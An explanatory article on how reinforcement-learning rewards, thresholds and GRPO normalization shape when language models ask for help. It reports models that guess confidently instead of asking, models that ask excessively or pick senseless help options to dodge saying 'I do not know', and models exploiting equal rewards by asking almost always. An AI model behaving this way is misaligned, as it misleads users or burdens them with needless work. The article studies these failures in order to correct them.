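# Training models to ask for help with reinforcement learning: how the reward decides when they ask

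## Asking for help as a choice the model is trained to make

Language models often receive questions that they cannot answer from the information given, for example because the user left out a detail or a photograph shows too little. Developers can train a model to ask for help in such cases. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. How often the trained model asks for help then depends heavily on how the program scores a request for help compared with a correct answer and a wrong one.

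*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models that read images ask their users for help, gives a simple example. A user shows the model a picture of some blue blocks with an object behind them and asks what the object is. Only the user can move the blocks. The model can respond in four ways. It can name the right object, which at this point takes luck or a recognizable edge sticking out; name a wrong one; abstain, declining to answer and asking for nothing; or ask the user to move the blocks, then answer from the new picture.

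Asking the user to move the blocks is a help request, meaning an output that asks a user or an expert for information, an action or an answer instead of giving a final answer. Abstaining and asking for help both avoid a false statement, but abstaining brings the user no closer to an answer. The 22 models that De Min and colleagues tested correctly identified an average of 8.2% of the objects behind blocks, compared with 98.3% of objects in plain view. They had already excluded pictures that the models could often guess at first sight, so the low figure mostly reflects how rarely the models got the user to move the blocks.

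### Reward, policy and calibration

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and each run draws one output according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different responses. Researchers call the drawn text a sampled output and the model that sets the probabilities a policy. In an example with invented numbers, a policy given the blue blocks question might produce a wrong guess in 60 runs out of 100, an abstention in 35, a help request in 3 and the right answer in 2.

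Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works, changes how often the model produces each kind of output. In reinforcement learning, a scoring program gives each sampled output a number called the reward. The algorithm compares these rewards and adjusts the model to produce the better-rewarded kind of output more often, so nobody has to write out the ideal response. When researchers write that a model "decides" to ask, they mean that its policy gives help requests a high probability on some inputs and a low one on others.

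The model has to track how likely its own answer is to be right in order to ask for help on the right inputs. Its estimates are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance turn out correct. Rules such as "answer when the chance of being right is high enough" depend on calibration. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which treats answering and abstaining as two actions, derives the accuracy of such a rule only under the idealized assumption that the model's estimate equals the true probability. It warns that a trained model may fall short of this ideal.

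Rewarding a model only for calibration or only for correctness can leave it poor at the other. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model rewarded only for calibration learned to output empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model rewarded only for correctness answered about 44% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence missed its actual success rate by about 46 percentage points, and nearly all of that error was overconfidence. Such a model has little basis for deciding when to answer and when to ask for help.

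### What counts as help

Much of the research concerns details that only the user knows. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks into a room full of jackets and asks "What size is that jacket?" Reasoning alone can't settle which jacket the person means. The missing details can matter much more in other cases. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) starts with a medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, then removes details until it describes only "a patient" with chest pain. The model must ask for the age, history and onset before it can name the most likely diagnosis.

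In the blue-blocks case, the user does something that gives the model better input. The same is true in De Min and colleagues' other scenarios, where the model can ask the user to rotate an object, add strokes to a rough sketch or improve a noisy image. The model then gets a new picture, which it still has to interpret.

Help can also be an expert's answer that somebody pays for, and the expert is often a larger model. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, let a cheap model do the work while a stronger one gives advice on request. On a set of software repair tasks the cheap model alone solved 18% for $11.48 and the strong model alone solved 62% for $45.90, which makes the advice worth having and also worth rationing. They express the trade as a return:

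return = Y − κN

Here Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the penalty for each. In their system, a small separate controller makes the choice, and neither language model is trained. The small model in *Learning to Ask* (2026) similarly gets missing information from a larger one, and it learns to write compact queries because it is penalized for the money it spends.

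Users' attention is also limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, where searching for an answer on one task leaves that person more capacity for the others. Some kinds of help are also more reliable than others. Once the blocks are removed, the models name the object almost every time, whereas advice from a model that itself fails on 38% of the tasks doesn't ensure success. A reward that gives both requests the same value doesn't account for this difference.

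### Why a reward for correct answers alone produces guessing

The standard reward for short factual questions, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes it, is one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an expression of uncertainty. Suppose the model's best guess has probability p of being right. The guess then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A help request earns 0, however sensible it is, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, which it almost always is. If the question about the blocks comes with four object names to choose from, a random pick earns a quarter of a point on average. Even guessing a stranger's birthday at random earns more than asking, at an average of 1/365 of a point.

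Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the general form of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where an unsure student does best to bluff. Requests for clarification are among the responses they list as getting no credit under such grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The proof concerns the best response to a grading scheme and does not show that training will find it.

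Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *TruthRL* that it does. They trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. A guess with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average and an abstention earns −1, so guessing scores higher for any p above zero, even though errors lose points. The share of abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering without retrieved documents, the averages over four question-answering benchmarks changed as follows.

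| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Wrong | 61.4% | 70.6% |
| Abstained (the remainder) | 15.9% | 0.8% |

Training raised accuracy by about six points, but it also raised wrong answers by about nine points, which anyone looking only at accuracy would miss. Wei and colleagues measured abstentions and did not give the model a way to ask for help, but a scorer that checks only for the correct answer gives a help request the same score as an abstention, since neither contains the correct answer.

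The argument depends on when the scoring happens. If the user replies to the question and the model then answers, a request for help can earn a reward later by making a better answer possible. If the program scores the first output and the exchange ends there, the request can't earn a reward.

In practice, models answer questions that lack a necessary premise. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed one needed fact from each of a set of school mathematics problems. Before any training for the task, four small models recognized the gap in only 4.6% to 52.6% of cases. Telling the models that information might be missing raised the range to 45.7% to 88.9%, which suggests that they miss gaps partly because they are in the habit of answering. Qiu and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards models for producing answers. Their figures are consistent with that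 explanation, though the before-and-after comparison in *TruthRL* is more direct evidence.

### Never asking and over-asking

A model that never asks fills every gap in its instructions with an assumption. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 300 programming and database tasks with several gaps in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, but 4% to 24% when they had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated user about them. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps.

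Over-asking is the opposite failure, in which the model requests help when it could have answered correctly without it or when the help cannot improve the answer. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. Sowietzki and colleagues observe that a model may recover from a mistake unaided, and that it may also need advice when it appears confident. The wording of the question also matters. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for a figure from a table that covers two years. When the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user restates the query and the model answers incorrectly. When it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year and the model answers correctly.

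The same model can fail in both directions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave an off-the-shelf model shopping conversations in which some references to a product were ambiguous and others were not. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its overall rate of asking gives no hint of this. From their counts, it asked in about 44% of all cases, when about 31% called for a question, which looks like a model that is slightly too cautious. Fewer than one in five of its questions fell on an ambiguous case. (Many were offers to put an item in the cart, and the prompt had not told the model that its job was to identify the product, so the result describes default behavior more than ability.)

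De Min and colleagues found another reason to distrust a high rate of asking. They replaced the useful help options with senseless ones, such as an offer to rewind the video when the input was a sketch. Some models largely stopped choosing help, but LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose the senseless options 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones. It had apparently been choosing help just to avoid answering "I do not know".

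Accuracy doesn't show whether a model asks for help when it should, because a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model checked. In the shopping test, the model's accuracy was 0.782, and a version that never asked reached 0.792, because most of the cases needed no question. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on image benchmarks without being given the images. High accuracy doesn't rule out over-asking either, since a model that asks before every answer may be right very often and still exhaust its users.

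Trinh and colleagues therefore score models on both recall and precision. Recall is the share of gaps that the model's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%. But every task in their benchmark contains gaps, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would interrupt a task that was complete from the start. To measure that, a test also needs cases where the model should answer at once, such as those in the shopping conversations, and it needs to count the errors on each kind of case separately.

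## Why equal rewards make asking the safe choice

Developers can encourage a model to ask for help by rewarding the request itself. De Min and colleagues did this when they trained two models on rough sketches and badly cropped photographs. Their scoring program gave 1 for naming the correct object and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A valid help request received a fixed reward of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the training run. Each exchange ended after one output, so the model was rewarded for asking without having to answer afterwards.

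Whether asking is worthwhile under such a scheme depends on p, the probability that the model's answer would be right. Answering earns, on average,

p × r_correct + (1 − p) × r_wrong

where r_correct and r_wrong are the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer. A valid help request earns r_ask every time. Asking therefore earns more when

r_ask > p × r_correct + (1 − p) × r_wrong

Subtracting r_wrong from both sides and dividing by r_correct − r_wrong gives

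p < (r_ask − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong)

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. If the model's probability of being right is below this threshold, asking earns more expected reward than answering. The threshold is how far r_ask is from r_wrong, as a fraction of the distance from r_wrong to r_correct. If r_ask is halfway between them, the threshold is 50%, whatever their values.

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the threshold is r_ask. If r_ask is 0.75, a model that answers instead of asking gains 0.25 if it is right and loses 0.75 if it is wrong. To break even, it has to be right three times for every mistake, or 75% of the time.

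When r_ask is 1, asking scores the same as a correct answer and one point more than a wrong one. Asking therefore scores higher on average whenever the answer might be wrong. Even a model that is 99.9% sure scores a thousandth of a point more on average by asking. De Min and colleagues expected that a lower reward for asking would make the model prefer to answer and fall back on help when unsure. When they made the rewards equal, one of their two models asked so often that it rarely gave a correct answer.

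### Three images and four rewards

An invented example shows how the threshold works. A model sees three kinds of image equally often and must choose one of four object names or ask for help. It has a 0.95 chance of naming the object correctly when the image is clear, 0.6 when the object is half hidden, and 0.25 when the object is fully hidden and it can only guess at random. The table shows which choice scores better for each image when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The last two columns give the average reward for making these choices and for always asking. All the figures are calculated from these chances and rewards.

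| r_ask | Clear (0.95) | Half hidden (0.6) | Fully hidden (0.25) | Average for best choices | Average for always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Answer | Answer | Answer | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Answer | Answer | Ask | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Answer | Ask | Ask | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Ask | Ask | Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If asking earns a reward of 0.2, the model does best by guessing even when it can see nothing of the object. Any reward below the chance that a random guess is right has this effect, so training with it gives the model no incentive to ask. The minimum reward needed depends on the number of options. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so a reward of 0.5 would only make asking as good as guessing. With ten, any reward above 0.1 would make asking worthwhile when the model knows nothing. The lowest reward De Min and colleagues tried was 0.5, well above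 the 0.25 that a random pick among their four object names would earn.

Small changes in the reward for asking often don't change the model's choices. In the example, every value between 0.25 and 0.6 leads to one set of choices, and every value between 0.6 and 0.95 leads to another. Even with a reward of 0.9, the model would still answer on the clear image. Real images vary much more in difficulty, so each increase in the reward would make the model ask about a few more of them instead of answering.

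When asking earns a reward of 1, a model that sensibly answers on the clear image and asks about the other two averages about 0.98, compared with 1 for asking every time. The difference is small, but it always favors asking, and the reward gives the model no reason to answer instead.

### Invalid requests and penalties for mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every request is valid. A model might instead ask for something that cannot help, such as more pen strokes when the input is a photograph. Suppose a request is valid with probability v and an invalid one earns the same as a wrong answer. The threshold then becomes

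v × (r_ask − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong)

With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold is v × r_ask. If r_ask is 0.75 and only 70% of the model's requests are valid (v = 0.7), the threshold falls to about 0.53, and the model gets a higher expected reward by answering on the half-hidden image than by asking.

Invalid requests also weaken the effect of equal rewards. A model whose requests are valid 90% of the time has a threshold of 0.9 even when r_ask is 1, so it should still answer on the clear image. This only helps while the model makes invalid requests, because the threshold rises towards 1 as its requests improve. It may hardly help in a multiple-choice format. The test prompts of De Min and colleagues list help options that suit the task, so any of them counts as a valid request.

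A penalty for wrong answers raises the threshold. If r_ask is 0.5, lowering r_wrong from 0 to −1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and lowering it to −3 raises it to 0.875. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to get models to abstain when unsure, uses a prompt that offers the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The formula gives a threshold of (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.7. Without the penalty it would be 0.4. Rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 would lead to the same choices, because 0.4 is 70% of the way from −1 to 1, just as 0.7 is from 0 to 1.

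Increasing the penalty for wrong answers can't correct for equal rewards. If r_ask equals r_correct, the top and bottom of the fraction are the same, so the threshold is 1 for any value of r_wrong. A larger penalty only makes the model lose more by answering. If r_ask instead equals r_wrong, the threshold is 0 and asking never earns more than answering. Wei and colleagues rewarded abstentions this way in their experiment.

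### Penalties that encode a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start from how sure the model should be before it answers, a confidence target t, and derive the penalty from it. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Putting these values into the formula gives

(0 + t/(1 − t)) / (1 + t/(1 − t)) = t

because the bottom of the fraction simplifies to 1/(1 − t). The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

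A target of 0 means no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The penalty grows quickly as the target approaches 1. It is 1 for a target of 0.5, 9 for 0.9, and 99 for 0.99. For a target of 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds, but their formula gives 3.

This scheme is equivalent to a reward for asking. If the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for asking and 0 for a wrong answer, subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. Those are the rewards in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues for a target of 0.75. A developer can therefore get the same threshold without negative rewards.

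Kalai and colleagues propose the scheme for benchmarks, with the target written into each question's instructions. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so developers would struggle to agree on one value. Stating the target allows objective grading even if the value is arbitrary, and a single model can then be the best at every target. Otherwise, a model that suits a lenient penalty will answer too often under a strict one. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE have similarly taken off marks for wrong answers or given equivalent credit for blanks.

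The scheme covers declining to answer but doesn't distinguish it from asking for help. If both earned 0, a model would have no incentive to ask, even though asking might lead to an answer. De Min and colleagues use a reward that does distinguish them, giving nothing for declining and always giving something for a valid request.

### Chow's reject option

The rule behind these thresholds is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in a 1957 paper on machines that read characters printed on checks, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could name the character or reject it as too ambiguous to read. He assigned a loss to each outcome: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading. To keep the expected loss as low as possible, the machine should name the most probable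 character only if its probability is at least

(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c)

and otherwise reject. A loss is a negative reward, so replacing each w with the corresponding −r turns this into the asking threshold.

Chow required a larger penalty for a misreading than for a rejection, and a larger penalty for a rejection than for a correct reading. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) requires the same order for classifiers that can reject. Equal rewards for asking and for answering correctly break the second requirement, because a rejection is then penalized no more than a correct reading. A check reader with equal rewards could avoid all penalties by rejecting every check.

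Later researchers often credit the rule to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* does. In a common version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and c for a rejection, so the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. The decision is the same at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96. A model can therefore follow the rule without precise estimates of its own accuracy, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the threshold.

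Chow also studied how errors fall as rejections rise. In the example with three images, a model that never asks gets 40% of all images wrong. Asking about the fully hidden ones reduces errors to 15%, and also asking about the half-hidden ones reduces them to 1.7%. Asking about the clear images too removes the remaining errors, but this final third of the requests prevents fewer than 2 errors per 100 images, so a user would have to answer about 20 questions to prevent each one. Equal rewards still make those requests worthwhile for the model.

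### When the rule applies

The derivation treats asking as a single decision with an immediate reward, and a fixed r_ask doesn't depend on how useful the help is. Suppose the model would name the object correctly 98% of the time after getting a better view. The better view would raise its chance of being right by 73 percentage points on the fully hidden image but by only 3 on the clear one, yet both requests would earn the same reward.

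*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule that accounts for the quality of the help. The model can answer a multiple-choice question itself or give up points to have an expert's answer replace its own. If the expert is right with probability a and the model loses k points for consulting, asking earns a − k on average, so the model should ask when p is below a − k. With an expert who is right 80% of the time and a total deduction of 0.2 points, the threshold is 0.6. In one variant, the model loses no points for consulting but loses x points when its own answer is wrong, which gives a threshold of (0.8 + x) / (1 + x). The general formula gives the same result when r_ask is 0.8 and r_wrong is −x.

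The rule also works only if the policy can tell easy cases from hard ones. If the model in the example couldn't distinguish the three kinds of image, it could only go by its average chance of answering correctly, which is 0.6. No fixed reward for asking would make it selective, because it would do best to always answer when r_ask is below 0.6 and always ask when r_ask is above 0.6. At 0.75 it would ask about every image, including the clear ones, even though the reward for asking is well below the reward for a correct answer. At 0.5 it would never ask.

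The seven openly available models that You and colleagues tested could tell easy questions from hard ones to some extent. The researchers gave them 2,291 questions and stated the scoring rules in the prompt, without training the models on them. All seven asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, the models asked on 38% to 98% of the questions they were least sure of, and on 0% to 52% of those they were most sure of.

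The models responded much less to the scores themselves. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. At the highest penalty, asking and getting a correct answer scored lower than answering wrongly without help, yet the models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. This seems to be partly because they have trouble combining the numbers. When the prompt gave them their own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking, they picked the higher-scoring action in only 59% to 69% of trials, compared with 83% to nearly 100% when it gave them the expected score of each action. Stating the rewards in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably make models follow the rule, but these results don't show what happens when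 training applies those rewards directly.

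## How GRPO turns the reward gap into behaviour

The asking threshold shows which choice earns more on average, but a training algorithm isn't given p, the model's chance of being right. It has only the rewards of a few sampled outputs. De Min and colleagues trained their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced this algorithm. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward, and compares each output's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs from the same prompt. This saves memory and computation, but the effect of a reward then depends on the other rewards in the group.

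### From rewards to probabilities

One round of GRPO has four steps:

1. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and De Min and colleagues used 8.
2. A scoring program gives each output a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around the mean.
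4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely.

The result of the third step is the output's advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Two safeguards limit the fourth step. For each token (a word or part of a word), let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model produced it. The algorithm maximizes the average over tokens of

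min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a well-rewarded token has risen by 20%, or that of a badly rewarded one has fallen by 20%. Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same outputs. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was always 1. The optional second term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the starting model. D measures the drift, and β, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, sets the size of the penalty.

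### A group of eight outputs

Suppose a group contains 3 correct answers, 1 wrong answer and 4 valid help requests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a valid request earns r_ask. If r_ask is 0.5, the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.331. The reward for a request is 0.125 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The table gives the advantages for three values of r_ask.

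| r_ask | Mean reward | Each correct answer | The wrong answer | Each request | All four answers together | All four requests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | +1.13 | −1.89 | −0.38 | +1.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.82 | −2.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1.51 | +1.51 |

The last two columns show whether the group moves the model toward answering or asking. At 0.5 the group moves the model toward answering, at 1 toward asking, and at 0.75 in neither direction. This is exact for a simple policy that first chooses whether to answer or ask and then words its output.

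Asking breaks even at r_ask = 0.75 because three of the four answers are correct. A request scores above the group's mean whenever r_ask is higher than the average reward of the answers, so the accuracy of the sampled answers replaces p in the threshold rule. This accuracy is a rough substitute, since a model with a 75% chance of being right gets all four answers right in 32% of such groups and at most two right in 26%. *TIAR* (2026), a method for teaching models to abstain, uses the sampled accuracy to set the reward for abstaining, which is 1 if every attempt in the group fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

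When r_ask is 1, a request has the same advantage as a correct answer, but the model still moves toward asking because the wrong answer's advantage of −2.65 outweighs the three correct answers' advantages of +0.38 each. Training also makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, but learning to recognize the object in a poor image is hard, and the model can avoid the mistake by asking instead. Groups with no wrong answer can't reverse the trend, because every output in them earns 1 and has an advantage of zero.

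The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the two models that De Min and colleagues trained, are consistent with this. In the tests, which unlike the training let a model ask repeatedly, it made an average of 0.4 requests per question before training. After training, it made 0.9 with r_ask at 0.5, 1.2 at 0.75 and 15.1 at 1. On questions about instructional videos, its accuracy was 55.6% with r_ask at 0.75 and 5.4% with r_ask at 1. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, made 3.7 requests per question after training with equal rewards, and its average accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. Equal rewards therefore don't always make a model ask excessively and lose accuracy within one training run. Both models went through about 27,000 training examples once, which may have been too few for LLaVA to reach that point.

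### Small gaps and no gap

A reward for asking slightly below 1 restores some pressure to answer, and normalization (the division by the standard deviation) makes that pressure surprisingly strong. Take a group of four correct answers and four requests. If r_ask is 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each request −1. If r_ask is 0.99, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. With c correct answers and a requests, they are

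correct answer: +√(a/c)

request: −√(c/a)

The reward for asking cancels out of the advantages, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 doesn't change them. Raising it from 0.99 to exactly 1 removes the whole signal in these groups, because the standard deviation and all the differences from the mean become zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero instead of undefined.

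*ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that zoom into large images, proves that GRPO's advantages don't change when every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. So if eleven of twelve outputs earn the same reward and the twelfth earns less, the twelfth's advantage is −3.3, however small the difference. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that in a group of two, normalization preserves only which reward is higher.

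Normalization can also change which choice training favors. In the clear-image example, the model answers correctly with probability 0.95, so if r_ask is 0.99, asking gets a slightly higher average reward. But with four answers and four requests in each group, all four answers are correct in 81% of groups, and each request there has an advantage of −1. In another 17%, one answer is wrong and each request has an advantage of only +0.36. Averaged over all such groups, a request has an advantage of −0.74, so training favors answering.

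In this example, the break-even point is a 75% chance of being right, but the threshold formula gives 99%. With r_ask at 0.75, the break-even point is about 66%. A developer who sets r_ask from the formula may therefore get a model that asks less than intended. Larger groups reduce the discrepancy because they are less likely to contain only correct answers.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides evidence that shrinking a reward term may not weaken its effect. The experiment gave agents a small extra reward for predictions at each step and varied that reward's weight over a tenfold range. The advantages reached between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across the weights, and the agents' performance collapsed at every weight.

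Normalization has the opposite effect when the model can't yet answer correctly. In a group of four wrong answers and four requests, each request gets an advantage of +1 whether r_ask is 0.1 or 0.9. *KARL* (2026) identifies the same problem for abstention. If the reward for abstaining is at all higher than the reward for a wrong answer, abstaining gets a positive advantage in such groups. These groups are common early in training if the model is rarely right. In a pilot experiment with rewards of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, the model began to abstain too often and never recovered.

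Other experiments with penalties for errors had better results. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which presents a theory of such collapses, notes that Wei and colleagues used the same three rewards successfully. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty for wrong answers, but a harsher penalty led to abstention on every question.

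### Groups without a signal

A model that always asks for help gets the same reward for all eight outputs in a group, whatever the value of r_ask. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A model that asks 99% of the time still produces eight requests in 92% of its groups, and it learns nothing from those groups either.

Suppose a group contains one answer and seven requests for help, with r_ask between 0 and 1. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. Training then moves the model back toward answering only if its answers are right more than half the time, even if r_ask is as low as 0.2. *Honesty Is a Race* adds that GRPO lowers the probability of correct actions it doesn't sample, which makes it even harder for a model to return to answers it has stopped giving.

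A model that never asks has the reverse problem. If all eight outputs are wrong answers, they all earn 0, and the model doesn't learn that a request would have earned more. In the opening example, the policy asked for help in 3 runs out of 100. At that rate, 22% of groups of eight contain at least one request, as do 86% of groups of 64. If the model asks once in 10,000 runs, fewer than one group of eight in a thousand contains a request. *S-GRPO* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem, in which the starting model almost never produces a valid response, so all the rewards are zero and learning stalls. The multiple-choice format may have helped De Min and colleagues avoid it, because their prompts listed valid requests among a few options.

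Groups without a signal are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that when every output is either right or wrong, a group of G outputs has no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% if the model is right half the time, but 66% if it is right 5% or 95% of the time. The average chance across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, is 44%.

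### Getting the first requests into the group

Many developers deal with the cold start by fine-tuning the model on written examples before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) first trains a model on dialogues that contain clarification questions, then uses GRPO with a simulated user to teach it when a question is necessary. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) does something similar for a model that can request a sharper crop of an image. Its examples mix direct answers with requests followed by answers, and training gives extra weight to the request because it is only a few tokens long but determines what happens next. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference for the drift penalty, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back toward never asking.

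*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models trained to do research, found that about half of the work it reviewed skipped this warm start. The rest reported steadier early training and faster learning, but it is still an open question how long a warm start should last.

Training on examples alone may not make a model ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,300 clarification dialogues, after which it asked for clarification on none of the test questions. GRPO with a reward only for the quality of the final answer raised this to 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones. With added rewards for asking, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. GRPO can reinforce only what the model produces, so the model must have sometimes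 asked for clarification during training, but the reward for answer quality alone did little to reinforce it.

A hint in the prompt may also produce requests. When De Min and colleagues told untrained models how a request could help, the models made an average of 1.9 more requests per question. They used hints only in testing, but hints during training could add requests to a group that would otherwise have none. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints during training for mathematics problems on which every attempt fails. A second model writes the hints and gets a higher reward for those that produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Its reward is lower when the correct answers depend heavily on the hint, because the model solving the problems must eventually manage without it.

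### Keeping a signal in both directions

The training prompts need to include cases the model can answer and cases it can't. If every image were unclear, asking every time could be the best policy. De Min and colleagues mixed clear and unclear images so that the model could learn to tell them apart. In groups sampled from clear images, correct answers get a higher reward than requests only if r_ask is below 1. If the rewards are equal, these groups provide no signal, so a good mixture of images can't make up for the missing reward gap.

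*DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it doesn't restore the signal on the discarded prompts. If a model always asks for help with one kind of image, discarding those groups doesn't change that behaviour. Drawing more outputs for the same prompt takes more computation, but makes it more likely that at least one will be an answer to compare with the requests for help.

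Another remedy is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean. In a group of four correct answers and four requests, each request gets −0.25 if r_ask is 0.5 and −0.005 if r_ask is 0.99, so the size of the gap matters again. The average advantage of a request becomes proportional to r_ask − p, which restores the original threshold. On the clear image with r_ask at 0.99, that average is +0.02 instead of −0.74. However, the model learns very slowly when the gap is small.

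*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation for a different reason: it gives questions unequal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so the division inflates its advantages compared with those of an evenly split group. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on Big-Math, very easy and very hard problems supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it.

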